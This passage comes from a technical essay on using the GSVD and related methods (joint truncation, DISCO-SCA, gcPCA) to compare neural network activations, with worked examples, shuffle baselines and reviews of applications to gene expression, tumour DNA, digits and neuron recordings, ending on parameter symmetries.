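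In the shared-units arrangement, the artefact instead grows with the number of inputs. Two unrelated layers of 512 units have no common components if each sees 200 inputs, 88 if each sees 300, and 512 if each sees 512 or more. More data makes the count less informative, because once the activations of both layers span the whole 512-dimensional space, every direction is common and only the strengths can distinguish one direction from another.

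### A tilt of one degree

With enough inputs, the count of common components is instead too low, because it misses any overlap that isn't exact, as the previous section showed. Let A have the single row (1, 0) and B the same row rotated by an angle t, (cos t, sin t). The GSVD gives one common component at t = 0, but at t = 1 degree it gives one component exclusive to each matrix and none in common, although the cosine between the rows is 0.99985.

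Any real pair of networks will be in the second situation. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Angle-based joint and individual variation explained*, note that noise usually gives a data matrix full rank even when the signal in it has low rank. Smilde and colleagues conclude that noisy datasets usually have no exact common space, because the noise has moved their spaces apart. Two networks that learned the same hundred patterns, each with its own small errors, would therefore have no common components on 10,000 inputs, just like two tables of random numbers.

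Keeping only the strongest directions of each matrix, using an ordinary SVD, can remove the counting artefact because it lowers the ranks, but it doesn't remove the discontinuity. In the example with single rows, this truncation changes nothing because each matrix already has rank 1. More generally, suppose both networks contain the same five patterns plus independent noise, and we truncate each matrix to rank 5. We then have two slightly different estimates of the same five-dimensional space. In a space of a thousand inputs, these estimates will almost certainly meet only at zero, so the stack has rank 10 and the count is 5 + 5 − 10 = 0.

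Truncating the matrices separately can still work if we allow a tolerance instead of requiring their row spaces to intersect exactly. Feng and colleagues truncate each matrix, then compute the principal angles between the two row spaces, which are the angles between their closest pairs of directions. They treat a pair as joint if its angle is below a bound estimated from the noise. This bound can be large, such as about 31 degrees in a toy example in *Non-iterative Joint and Individual Variation Explained* (2015). The GSVD has no such tolerance, so we have to bring the two row spaces together before using it.

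### Joint truncation

Joint truncation does this by cleaning the two matrices together. Van Deun, Van Mechelen and colleagues (2012), in *DISCO-SCA and Properly Applied GSVD as Swinging Methods*, call the whole procedure the adapted GSVD. It has four steps:

1. Put A on top of B to form the stack.
2. Take the ordinary SVD of the stack and keep only the R largest singular values. This gives the closest matrix of rank R in the least-squares sense.
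3. Cut the result back into an upper part Â and a lower part B̂.
4. Compute the GSVD of Â and B̂.

After step 2, every row from either network is a weighted sum of the same R patterns. With only R patterns available, two nearly parallel patterns usually merge into one direction between them. The plain GSVD reproduces A and B exactly, so it cannot treat any part of them as noise. In simulations by Van Deun and colleagues, joint truncation recovered common structure that the plain GSVD had largely missed.

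To see the steps at work, take the small example and tilt B's first row by 10 degrees towards the fourth input:

| | input 1 | input 2 | input 3 | input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unit 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, unit 1 | 0.985 | 0 | 0 | 0.174 |
| B, unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After the tilt, the stack has rank 4, so the exact GSVD gives 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 common components, down from one. The singular values of the stack are 2.231, 1, 1 and 0.156. The last is much smaller than the others, so we drop it and keep R = 3. This replaces the first row of each matrix with a multiple of the same pattern, (0.999, 0, 0, 0.035), with length 1.999 in A and 0.990 in B. The second rows don't change.

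The truncated matrices each have rank 2 and their stack has rank 3, so there is one common component again. Its c² is 1.999² / (1.999² + 0.990²), or about 0.80, as it was before the tilt. The truncation removed about 0.1% of the sum of squares of A's first row and about 2% of B's.

The surviving pattern is about 2 degrees from A's first row and 8 degrees from B's. It is closer to A's only because A's row is twice as long. It lies in neither original row space. Smilde and colleagues note that methods for noisy data generally have to use either a compromise like this one or a separate version of the common pattern for each matrix. Joint truncation uses the compromise, so a shared pattern in its results is one that both networks are close to, and we still have to check how close.

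Joint truncation also changes what the counts mean. With hundreds of units in each layer and R of perhaps 20, both Â and B̂ will usually have rank 20, so all 20 components are common in the strict sense. Only their strengths then distinguish what both networks have from what only one has. Van Deun and colleagues call a component common if c² is near 0.5 and distinct if it is near 0 or 1. Smilde and colleagues concede that the choice of boundaries is somewhat arbitrary.

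### Common components that joint truncation invents

Joint truncation merges directions that are far apart as readily as close ones. If we tilt B's first row by 60 degrees instead of 10, the smallest singular value still belongs to the direction that separates the two first rows, so truncation to rank 3 still produces a common component. The component's c² is 0.92, but truncation keeps only 36% of the sum of squares of B's first row.

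The two single rows show the problem more plainly. If we truncate them jointly to rank 1, the surviving pattern lies halfway between them, and by symmetry c² is 0.5 at every angle:

| angle between rows | cosine | exact GSVD | c² after joint truncation | share of each row kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | one common | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1° | 0.99985 | two distinct | 0.5 | 99.99% |
| 60° | 0.5 | two distinct | 0.5 | 75% |
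| 89° | 0.017 | two distinct | 0.5 | 51% |

When the angle t between the rows is 89 degrees, they have almost nothing in common, yet joint truncation produces a perfectly balanced component. The strengths do not depend on the angle. The share of each row that survives does, and equals (1 + cos t)/2. This share is 50% even for perpendicular rows, so 51% is a very poor score.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. With 10,000 inputs, the two unrelated layers of 512 units have no counting artefact, and the exact GSVD correctly finds nothing in common. If the layers are Gaussian noise and we truncate jointly to 20 components, the 20 leading directions of the stack mix the units of both networks at random, and a calculation for random subspaces puts every c² between about 0.36 and 0.64. The usual rule would then count most or all of the 20 components as common. Together they explain only about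 3% of the sum of squares, which shows that they are an artefact.

The exact GSVD misses agreement that is slightly imperfect, while joint truncation can show agreement where there is none. Joint truncation still seems sensible to use, since exact agreement never occurs in practice, but its output needs checking.

### Checks on a common component

The first thing to report beside c² is how much of each network's sum of squares the component explains, because a pattern can be central to one network and marginal in the other. Smilde and colleagues give an example from food science, using a different method. Tasters rated the smell and taste of flavoured waters, and the one common component explained 86% of the variation in smell but only 26% in taste.

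A more direct check is to return to the original activations. Each component has weights u over the first network's units and weights v over the second's. Applying them to the untruncated matrices gives u^T A and v^T B, two lists with one number per input, which we can compare. Their cosine is 0.985 in the example with the 10-degree tilt but 0.017 for the two rows at 89 degrees, so the false component fails the check. It is better to use inputs that were not used in the fit, because truncation favours directions in which the two matrices happen to agree. Without truncation, new inputs are essential, because the two lists for a common component are always exactly proportional on the original inputs.

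The choice of R can also distort the common part. If R is too small, unrelated directions merge. If it is too large, the discontinuity returns, and in the small example raising R from 3 to 4 loses the common component. Van Deun and colleagues plot how much each successive direction explains in each matrix and look for a sudden drop, which may come at a different place in each. In their measurements of *E. coli* metabolites by two chemical techniques, it came after five directions for one technique and after three for the other. They kept five because they also wanted the components that only the first technique could detect.

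When no value of R is clearly right, we can try several and see which components persist. Smilde and colleagues did this with three sets of blood measurements, truncating each table separately and then applying an extension of canonical correlation analysis. They ran all 64 combinations of five to eight directions per table, and 85% of them gave the same number of common components. *GSVD for Geometry-Grounded Dataset Comparison* leaves a similar test of its method to future work.

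We should also vary the number of inputs. If the number of common components in an untruncated GSVD falls by one for every input we add, as it does between 512 and 1,024 inputs in the example above, the count reflects the size of the table. A pattern that both networks really compute should still appear when we double the inputs, and its recipes should stay roughly the same (or at least span the same subspace, if several components have similar strengths).

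Scale affects joint truncation in two ways. It changes c², as in the plain GSVD, and it influences which directions survive, because the matrix with larger entries contributes more to the leading singular values of the stack. A layer with many more units or larger activations can therefore determine most of the R directions kept. Smilde and colleagues suggest dividing each matrix by the square root of its sum of squares, which makes both sums of squares equal to 1. In the tilted example, A is divided by √5 and B by √2, and the common component's c² drops from 0.80 to 0.62. The new value is easier to interpret because c²/s² is now the fraction of A that the component accounts for divided by the fraction of B, here roughly 80% divided by 50%. Even a pattern that two networks share exactly will have c² = 0.5 only if it accounts for the same fraction of each matrix.

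### What would chance give?

These figures mean little unless we know what values unrelated networks would give. For angles, *Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)* (2022) describes one way to find out, which is to draw random directions, measure their angles to a fixed subspace, and take a low percentile of those angles as the limit. A direction whose estimated angle isn't safely below the limit can't be distinguished from a random one. The limit depends heavily on the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a random direction is typically about 82 degrees from a 20-dimensional subspace, but with 40 inputs the angle is only about 45 degrees.

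Real activations are less uniform than random directions, so a better baseline uses the activations themselves. We can shuffle the columns of B but not A. B keeps its rank, its singular values and the correlations between its units, but its columns no longer line up with the same inputs as A's. Then we repeat the whole analysis, including the scaling and the truncation, and count the components that still look common. For the unrelated layers with 400 inputs, the shuffled count would be 400 again, so the original 400 was not evidence of shared structure.

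Gröger and colleagues developed this kind of baseline for similarity scores. They show why it is needed with the sum of squared covariances between the units of two networks, which can be far from zero even when the networks are unrelated. For uncorrelated units with variance 1, its average is the product of the two networks' widths divided by n − 1, where n is the number of inputs. With 512 units in each network and 1,025 inputs, the average is 256.

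Their procedure compares the real score with 200 shuffled ones. To be significant at the 5% level, the real score has to be among the ten highest of the 201. This correction removed most of the apparent convergence mentioned in the first section. They computed centred kernel alignment (CKA), a normalised comparison of two Gram matrices, for 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it.

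If a researcher tries many pairs of layers or many values of R and reports the best match, each shuffled run has to include the same search, because the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues also warn that shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video, for example, aren't interchangeable and would need a restricted shuffle that keeps each video's frames together.

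Shuffling can show that two networks respond to the same inputs in related ways, but not that training is the reason. The two random layers that take the same 784 pixels as input would pass the test easily, because they share 240 dimensions when the images are correctly paired and, given enough images, none after a shuffle. To rule out overlap that exists without training, we also need to run the comparison on untrained networks.

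*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Cui and colleagues made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained image classifier, and compared the networks' first layers on 20 images. The CKA was 0.99 for this pair, but only 0.95 for the trained classifier and its own fine-tuned version. The random pair scored higher because images with similar pixels also get similar activations in an early layer, whatever the weights. After Cui and colleagues removed the part of each Gram matrix that was predictable from the pixel similarities, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, which is the order one would expect.

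They also used 50 random networks as a baseline and counted how often a pair of trained networks scored clearly above it. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, every trained pair did so with the corrected score, compared with none or 28% with the original score, depending on how they had made the random networks. In the last two blocks, no trained pair did so with either score. The networks in each pair had been trained on different image collections, so their later layers may have had less in common.

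Untrained networks can also share different kinds of structure from trained ones. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) looks for dimensions that recur across many vision models, and repeats the search with randomly initialised versions of all 79 architectures. Among trained models, the more widely shared a dimension was, the better it predicted activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects (correlation 0.74). Among untrained models, the correlation was 0.06. In a GSVD of two trained networks, the most interesting components are therefore those with no equivalent when we run the same architectures, untrained, on the same inputs.

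## How well has the method worked on real data?

The published results all come from gene activity, tumour DNA, bacterial metabolites, images and recordings of neurons, and none come from a pair of trained networks. On these data the GSVD has mostly succeeded at finding what only one matrix contains, but it has done worse at finding what both contain unless the researchers first truncated the matrices jointly.

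### Yeast and human cells

Alter, Brown and Botstein (2003), in *Generalized singular value decomposition for comparative analysis of genome-scale expression data sets*, proposed the GSVD for comparing two datasets and tried it on data from dividing cells. One matrix holds the activity of 4,523 yeast genes and the other that of 12,056 human genes. Both have 18 columns, one for each time point. The method doesn't require matching yeast genes to human genes, but it does require matching the time points, which here are matched only by their order. The yeast measurements were 7 minutes apart and the human ones 2 hours apart, so the last column is 119 minutes after the first in the yeast matrix and 34 hours after it in the human matrix.

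Alter and colleagues describe each component by an "angular distance", arctan(c/s) − 45°, where c is its strength in yeast. The distance is 0° for equal strength, 45° for a component that only yeast has and −45° for one that only the human cells have. With 18 columns and thousands of rows, all 18 components are almost certainly common in the strict sense, so the sorting depends entirely on this angle:

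| components | angular distance | c² | interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | above 26° | above 0.89 | yeast's response to a pheromone |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0° to 11° | 0.50 to 0.69 | cell cycle, in both |
| 6 | about 0° | about 0.5 | recovery from the pheromone in yeast, from stress in human cells |
| 14, 15, 16 | −30° to 0° | 0.07 to 0.50 | cell cycle, in both |
| 17, 18 | below −30° | below 0.07 | human cells' response to stress |

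The pheromone and the stress come from the original experiments, in which researchers treated the yeast with a pheromone and the human cells with a chemical block to make the cells divide in step. The remaining seven components were weak in both matrices.

The cell-cycle interpretation has good support. Alter and colleagues found that, for each of the six components, cell-cycle genes were far more common among the genes with the largest weights in each organism than expected by chance. The split between common and distinct parts also agrees with an independent experiment. Two yeast genes, KAR4 and CIK1, peak together in the pheromone components but almost half a cycle apart in the cell-cycle components. Other researchers had already shown that CIK1 depends on KAR4 during mating but not during ordinary cell division.

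Component 6 is harder to reconcile with the idea that balanced components represent shared knowledge. It is almost perfectly balanced, and its pattern is an early rise on top of a wave. But its leading genes belong to the pheromone response in yeast and to the stress response in human cells. Both cultures had just been through a disruptive treatment, so both show an early disturbance, and the GSVD matched two different processes by their timing. Alter and colleagues recognised this only because they knew what the genes do.

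Grouping the six cell-cycle components under one label also overstates how unified they are. The yeast recording covers two cell cycles and the human one two and a half. Components 3 to 5, which are weighted towards yeast, have two waves, and components 14 to 16, which are weighted towards the human cells, have two and a half. Each organism's own rhythm therefore seems to have produced three components. They can appear common to both organisms partly because the rhythms overlap. Over the same stretch, a smooth curve with two waves can have a correlation of about 0.7 with one that has two and a half, if their phases are right. The conclusion is still correct, since both organisms do have a cell cycle. But the columns were not aligned by stage of the cycle, a problem that doesn't arise for two networks that see the same images.

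### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows exactly which components the method should return for real cells, so Van Deun and colleagues simulated data with a known answer. Their two matrices had 144 and 44 rows and shared 28 columns. Six planted components made up 80% of the variation in each matrix, and random noise made up the rest. Common components had equal strength in both matrices, and distinct components had zero strength in one of them.

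They compared the GSVD with their own rival method, DISCO-SCA (simultaneous component analysis with rotation to common and distinctive components). DISCO-SCA starts from the same R leading directions of the stack as joint truncation, then rotates them so that each distinct component has weights as close to zero as possible in the matrix where it should be absent. The analyst has to specify how many components of each kind there are, or try every combination (21 when R is 5) and keep the one closest to its target.

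The table gives the share of each matrix that six components explained. It also gives the average agreement between the planted and recovered patterns over 100 simulations, where 1 is perfect:

| planted components | GSVD, explained | DISCO-SCA, explained | GSVD, recovery | DISCO-SCA, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three distinct in each matrix | 82%, 84% | 85%, 86% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| two common, two distinct in each | 41%, 55% | 84%, 86% | 0.82 | 0.99 |
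| six common | 24%, 48% | 84%, 86% | 0.55 | 0.96 |

The plain GSVD does well when the two matrices share no components and gets worse as they share more, which is a serious problem for anyone using it to find what two networks have in common. Recovery of the recipes fell even more than recovery of the patterns. With six common components, the plain GSVD scored only 0.34 for the recipes in the first matrix and 0.43 in the second, while DISCO-SCA scored 0.93 and 0.94.

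The near-ties described earlier probably explain much of this. Both noisy matrices have rank 28, so the GSVD returns 28 common components, which it sorts by the ratio of their strengths in the two matrices, regardless of size. Planted distinct components have ratios near zero or infinity, far from most of the noise, but planted common components have ratios near 1, as do some noise directions. The GSVD can't reliably separate the planted common components from this noise, so it mixes them, and the six largest components contain only part of the signal.

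Joint truncation removes most of the noise before the ratios are used. This repaired the fit, and the explained shares match those of DISCO-SCA in all three cases. Recovery also improved but stayed below that of DISCO-SCA. Van Deun and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to how they generated the data, which suited the final rotation in DISCO-SCA. The simulation is therefore strong evidence against the plain GSVD, but only weak evidence for preferring DISCO-SCA to joint truncation.

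### The same cells, analysed again

Van Deun and colleagues then reanalysed the yeast and human data, starting with the first 12 time points. They gave every gene the same total variation and scaled the two matrices so that the larger human matrix would not dominate. Five components from the plain GSVD explained 52% of the human data and 72% of the yeast data. Joint truncation raised these figures to 73% and 81%, the same as for DISCO-SCA.

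As a check on the biology, they measured how well the five components kept genes from the same stage of the cell cycle together and genes from different stages apart. They expressed this as a correlation, and repeated it with all 18 time points:

| | human, 12 points | yeast, 12 points | human, 18 points | yeast, 18 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain GSVD | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| joint truncation | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
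| DISCO-SCA | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

More data made the plain GSVD perform much worse. This fits the explanation above, since each extra column adds another component the signal can spread across.

Alter and colleagues found the cell cycle with the plain GSVD and all 18 time points, but they chose components differently from Van Deun and colleagues. They looked through the components and picked out six by their shape and their genes, whereas Van Deun and colleagues kept the five that explained the most. The two groups also prepared the data differently. The cell cycle was probably present in the plain GSVD both times, but spread over components that one could recognise only by knowing what to look for, and with two networks we usually wouldn't know that.

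The *E. coli* metabolite data gave a similar result. Five plain GSVD components explained 17% of the measurements from one chemical technique and 59% from the other, compared with 51% and 68% after joint truncation. DISCO-SCA found one common component, which followed how long the bacteria had been fermenting. Joint truncation gave almost identical components to DISCO-SCA.

Both studies had far fewer columns than rows: 18 columns and 16,579 rows in total for the cells, and 28 columns and 188 rows for the metabolites. Most network comparisons have the opposite shape, with thousands of inputs as columns and hundreds of units as rows. The previous section showed that noisy matrices with enough columns have no exactly common components, so the plain GSVD fails by finding none, rather than by estimating them inaccurately. Neither the figures of 24% and 48% nor the success of joint truncation carries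 over to this case, and nobody has tested joint truncation on real network activations of this shape.

The shared-units arrangement, which suits comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, gives matrices of the shape that Van Deun and colleagues studied, because the columns are units and there can be many more inputs than units. But a model and its fine-tuned version should have most of their structure in common, and the plain GSVD did worst in that case.

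van der Kloet, Sebastián-León and colleagues (2016), in *Separating common from distinctive variation*, give a warning about matrices with more shared columns than rows. It concerns DISCO-SCA and a related method, JIVE (joint and individual variation explained), but applies equally to joint truncation. The common pattern can lie partly outside a matrix's row space, as in the earlier example with the 10-degree tilt. If we then subtract the common part from a matrix to see what remains, we put into the remainder the negative of something that was never there. They suggest projecting the common part back onto the original row space and measuring what is lost. For B in that example, the loss would be about 2% of the pattern's squared length.

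They also tested how the methods choose the number of common components. When they planted one common component that made up 11% of the first matrix and 62% of the second, DISCO-SCA and JIVE both selected zero. When given the correct numbers of components, DISCO-SCA recovered them perfectly, but JIVE labelled 83% of the first matrix and none of the second as common. A comparison of two networks could likewise miss a pattern that is important in one and minor in the other.

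### Tumour DNA

The best evidence that a GSVD component can replicate in new data concerns a distinct component. Lee, Alpert and colleagues (2012), in *GSVD Comparison of Patient-Matched Normal and Tumor aCGH Profiles*, compared tumour DNA with normal DNA from the same 251 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. In each data matrix, the columns were patients and the rows were more than 211,000 positions in the genome, measured for extra or missing copies.

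One roughly balanced component separated the patients by sex. The 86 patients with the highest values included 84 of the 86 women. This is expected because women's extra X chromosome is present in both tumour and normal DNA. The component most exclusive to the tumours varied with the centre that had processed the samples, and the second most exclusive was related to how long the patients survived. The five components most exclusive to the normal DNA all varied with processing details such as centres, scanners and scan dates.

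Of the seven most one-sided components, six were artefacts of how the laboratories had produced the data and one was related to the disease. Lee and colleagues reasonably count it as a success that the GSVD separated the artefacts from the biology without any information about them. But they needed records of dates and scanners to identify which components were artefacts. Similarly, a component found in only one network could come from a difference in image preprocessing, for example.

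Ponnapalli, Bradley and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective clinical trial experimentally validates glioblastoma genome-wide pattern of DNA copy-number alterations*, tested the survival component on 79 new patients. They correlated each tumour's DNA with the pattern and split the patients at a correlation of 0.15, the cutoff from the earlier work. Median survival was about 8 months for the 70 patients above the cutoff and 35 months for the nine below it. At any given time, patients above the cutoff had about 3.5 times the risk of death. In pairs with one patient from each group, the patient below the cutoff lived longer 78% of the time.

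Nine patients is a small group, and Orly Alter was the senior researcher on both the new study and the original. Still, few components from any matrix factorisation have passed a test like this. It is harder to say how much credit the GSVD deserves. The survival component was also the largest in the tumour data, with 22% of the total, so an ordinary SVD of the tumours alone might have found a similar one. The GSVD's clearest contribution was to keep the sex difference out of the pattern.

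### Handwritten digits

The published work closest to neural networks is *GSVD for Geometry-Grounded Dataset Comparison*, from March 2026, which compares handwritten digits pixel by pixel. Its main product is an angle for each test image. Suppose A holds images of the digit 4 and B holds images of the digit 9. Take a new image z and write it as a weighted sum of the 4s, using the smallest weights that work. Then do the same with the 9s. If the two lists of weights have lengths ‖x‖ and ‖y‖, the angle is

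θ(z) = arctan(‖x‖ / ‖y‖).

An image has an angle near 0° if building it from 4s takes a much shorter vector of coefficients than building it from 9s, and an angle of 45° if the two lengths are equal. If the image z is a single GSVD pattern with strengths c and s, the lengths are in the proportion 1/c to 1/s, so the angle is arctan(s/c), as in matrix trigonometry.

The paper plots these angles for all the test images of four pairs of digits. For 1 and 5, the two digits pile up at opposite ends of the range. For 4 and 9, more of the images fall near 45°. An appendix measures the separation by the Fisher–Rao distance between the two histograms, which is 2 arccos(Σ √(P_i Q_i)), where P_i and Q_i are the fractions of each digit's images in bin i. The distance is 0 for identical histograms and π, or about 3.14, for histograms that don't overlap at all. The sum inside the brackets measures the overlap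 from 0 to 1, and we can work it out from the distance:

| digits | Fisher–Rao distance | overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 7 | 2.77 | 0.18 |
| 1 and 5 | 2.73 | 0.20 |
| 3 and 9 | 2.67 | 0.24 |
| 4 and 9 | 2.34 | 0.39 |

The order is sensible, and even 4 and 9 are fairly well separated. Without retuning, the same procedure on pictures of clothing separated T-shirts from trainers better than it separated trainers from ankle boots. The test images played no part in the decomposition, so the strengths carry information about the classes.

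Most of the common components could follow from the number of pixels and images, and would then appear whether or not 4s look like 9s. With 900 images of each digit and only 784 pixels, two sets of pure noise would each have rank 784, and every component would be common. Real digits have blank margins, which lower the ranks, but the same argument applies. Suppose that each digit's images use 500 pixels, that 450 of these are the same for both digits, and that the images vary enough to have full rank on the pixels they use. The two digits together then use 550 pixels, so the number of common components is 500 + 500 − 550 = 450, one for every pixel that both digits use.

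The angle seems to rely on this. It is strictly defined only for images that both sets can build exactly. For other images, the method uses a pseudoinverse, which assigns zero cost to any pattern a set lacks, when the cost should be infinite. If the four columns of the small example are treated as pixels, an image made of the common pattern alone has an angle of 27°. Adding an equal amount of the pattern that only A has raises the cost for A from 1.12 to 1.5, while the cost for B stays at 2.24. The angle rises to 34°, so adding a pattern that only A has makes the image appear closer to B. This hardly matters when nearly every direction is common. But two networks compared on many inputs may have few or no exactly common components, and the angle could then be badly misleading. The paper leaves images outside the common space to future work, along with the effects of noise and of how many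 directions to keep.

It also leaves learned representations to future work. It suggests building A and B from the embeddings of a convolutional network or a transformer, because these may suit a linear method better than pixels do. This would still compare two classes of input inside one network rather than two networks.

### Recordings of neurons

In *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested a method closely related to the GSVD on brain recordings made before and after an experience. Such recordings are the nearest biological equivalent of a model before and after fine-tuning. Both recordings contain the same neurons, so matching neurons one to one is safe.

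An earlier method, contrastive PCA, looks for a weighting of the neurons whose activity varies much more in recording A than in recording B. It subtracts a multiple α of B's covariance matrix from A's and takes the leading eigenvectors. The answer depends on α, and there is usually no way to know which α is right. In a simulation with two planted directions, α = 2 found them and other values gave equally plausible wrong answers. Generalised contrastive PCA (gcPCA) avoids the choice by using a ratio. For a weighting w and covariance matrices C_A and C_B, its symmetric version maximises

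w^T (C_A − C_B) w / w^T (C_A + C_B) w.

The value is 1 if the weighted activity varies only in A, −1 if it varies only in B, and 0 if it varies equally in both.

The GSVD weightings solve the gcPCA problem. If we scale the matrices so that C_A = A^T A and C_B = B^T B, then the weighting w_i of component i satisfies C_A w_i = c_i² x_i and C_B w_i = s_i² x_i, as shown earlier. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (C_A − C_B) w_i = (c_i² − s_i²) x_i. Adding them gives (C_A + C_B) w_i = x_i, because c_i² + s_i² = 1. So (C_A − C_B) w_i = (c_i² − s_i²)(C_A + C_B) w_i, which is the gcPCA problem with the value c_i² − s_i², or 2c_i² − 1. A component with c² = 0.8 has the value 0.6, and a balanced one, with c² = 0.5, has the value 0.

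The recordings came from the hippocampus of rats that had learned to run along a track with an unpleasant puff of air at one spot. Earlier work had shown that after the task, the neurons replay the patterns of activity from the runs. Finding replay normally requires a template taken from the runs. De Oliveira and colleagues instead found components by contrasting the rest period after the task with the one before it, without using the runs. When they projected the runs onto the two leading components, the start of the track, the site of the air puff and the end fell in different regions, much as they did when the researchers applied ordinary PCA to the runs. Ordinary PCA on either rest period alone did not show this separation.

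This result is encouraging for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because the method isolated what the experience had added without any prior information about what to look for. However, the match with the runs is visual, and de Oliveira and colleagues describe it only as qualitatively similar. Like the tumour result, this one concerns a difference between two recordings, not what they share.

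Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi (2025), in *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition*, pointed out that the method was less new than it looked. The original algorithm takes a matrix M with M² = C_A + C_B and finds the eigenvectors u of M⁻¹(C_A − C_B)M⁻¹. If we substitute u = Mw and multiply by M, we get

(C_A − C_B) w = λ (C_A + C_B) w,

which is a generalised eigenvalue problem that standard software can solve. A 2018 method called discriminative PCA had already used the same idea to get rid of α. Woller and colleagues also argued that gcPCA is a supervised method, since the researcher effectively labels the data by dividing it into A and B.

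In *Response to comment on "Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets"*, de Oliveira and Sjulson (2025) accepted the equivalence and said that gcPCA belongs to a family of methods based on this eigenvalue problem. They rejected the word "supervised" because the method uses the labels to set up a contrast, not to predict them. Whatever the method is called, somebody chose the split. Any two stretches of noisy data will have some direction that varies more in one than in the other, so the leading component should be compared with the one an arbitrary split would give.

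The toolbox has a version that forces its components to be perpendicular. It finds them one at a time, alternating between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Woller and colleagues worried that components with small eigenvalues might be noise and would restrict the later ones. De Oliveira and Sjulson replied that the smallest eigenvalues are large negative numbers, which belong to whatever is strongest in B, and that values near zero are in the middle of the order. The balanced components are among those in the middle, so the perpendicular version finds the components shared by the two recordings last, after the earlier ones have ruled out most directions.

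## Which aspects of a representation does training leave undetermined?

The data and the training objective only partly determine a trained network's activations, since many settings of its weights give the same outputs. We need to know how much they determine before drawing strong conclusions from a pattern that two networks share or fail to share.

### Identifiable up to what?

In statistics, a model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different probabilities. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense because we can reorder their hidden units without changing the probabilities they produce, as Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) note in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*.

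A more useful question is how far two solutions can differ. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, define this for any two networks that reach the lowest possible expected loss. Let f(x) and f′(x) be their representations of an input x. The representation is identifiable up to a class of transformations if some transformation h in that class gives f(x) = h(f′(x)) for every input, and nearly identifiable if the two sides never differ by more than a small ε. A smaller class means that training has determined more:

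| class of transformations | what two solutions share | what can differ |
|---|---|---|
| permutations | the units and their activations | the order of the units |
| signed permutations | the units, apart from sign | order and signs |
| rotations and reflections | lengths of activation vectors and angles between them | the individual units |
| invertible linear maps | the row space | units, lengths and angles |

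Nelson and colleagues call agreement between training runs "statistical identifiability". They distinguish it from "structural identifiability", which also requires the representation to match real factors behind the data. Two image classifiers that both rely on the background could agree perfectly without meeting that additional requirement.

Training leaves parts of a representation undetermined for two reasons. Some changes to the weights do not change the outputs on any input. Training can also end at networks that compute different functions but fit the data equally well.

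### Same outputs, different activations

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) surveys the first kind of freedom, which is usually called parameter symmetry. A layer of two ReLU units is enough to show it. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its weighted sum if that is positive, and zero otherwise. On the four photographs from the first section, let unit 1 respond to cats and unit 2 to cars, and let the output be 2 × unit 1 + 4 × unit 2. To build a second network, swap the units, then multiply the cat unit's incoming weights and bias by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4. The output is now 4 × unit 1 + 0.5 × unit 2:

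| | cat | car | cat and car | empty street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first network, unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| first network, unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| second network, unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| second network, unit 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| output of either network | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The swap alone would keep all the angles between photographs, but the rescaling changes some of them. In the first network, the photograph with both objects has a cosine of 0.71 with both the cat photograph and the car photograph. In the second network, the cosines are 0.97 and 0.24. Someone who looked only at the second network's activations might conclude that it mainly represents cats, although the two networks behave identically.

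Permuting a layer's units leaves the network's output unchanged if the layer applies the same function to each unit separately and each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights move together. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, a number with 1,167 digits. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) adds that the positions inside a convolutional filter can't be permuted this way, because they have a fixed spatial meaning and reordering them gives a different convolution. It also distinguishes universal symmetries, which preserve the output for all weights, from accidental ones, which do so only for particular weights. For example, if two units have identical incoming weights, their total outgoing weight can be split in any proportion without changing the output.

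Rescaling is possible only with certain activation functions. It works for ReLU because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for every positive α, but not for negative α. Rescaling doesn't work for tanh, but flipping signs does, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

A general rotation does not commute with either activation function. For example, if the rotation has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) and the two weighted sums are (1, −1), applying ReLU and then rotating gives (0.6, 0.8), while rotating and then applying ReLU gives (1.4, 0.2). The next layer's weights can't undo this difference for all inputs.

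Training leaves even more undetermined when a network has spare units. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of symmetries affects the activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling units. An added unit can compute anything if its outgoing weight is zero. In the example, a third ReLU unit could respond only to the empty street, with activations (0, 0, 0, 1). The output would stay the same, but the row space would gain a dimension, and a GSVD could not reveal that the output doesn't depend on the added unit.

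Theiss and colleagues demonstrated the effect on XOR, a task in which the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. They added and rescaled units to make networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices. They also made networks that compute different functions but have highly correlated Gram matrices.

In their theory, however, some features are essential in ReLU networks connected by these symmetries. For each essential feature, every version of the network must keep at least one unit with the same boundary between "on" and "off". The additions can't remove an essential feature, though they can hide it in a similarity score.

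### Rotating a transformer

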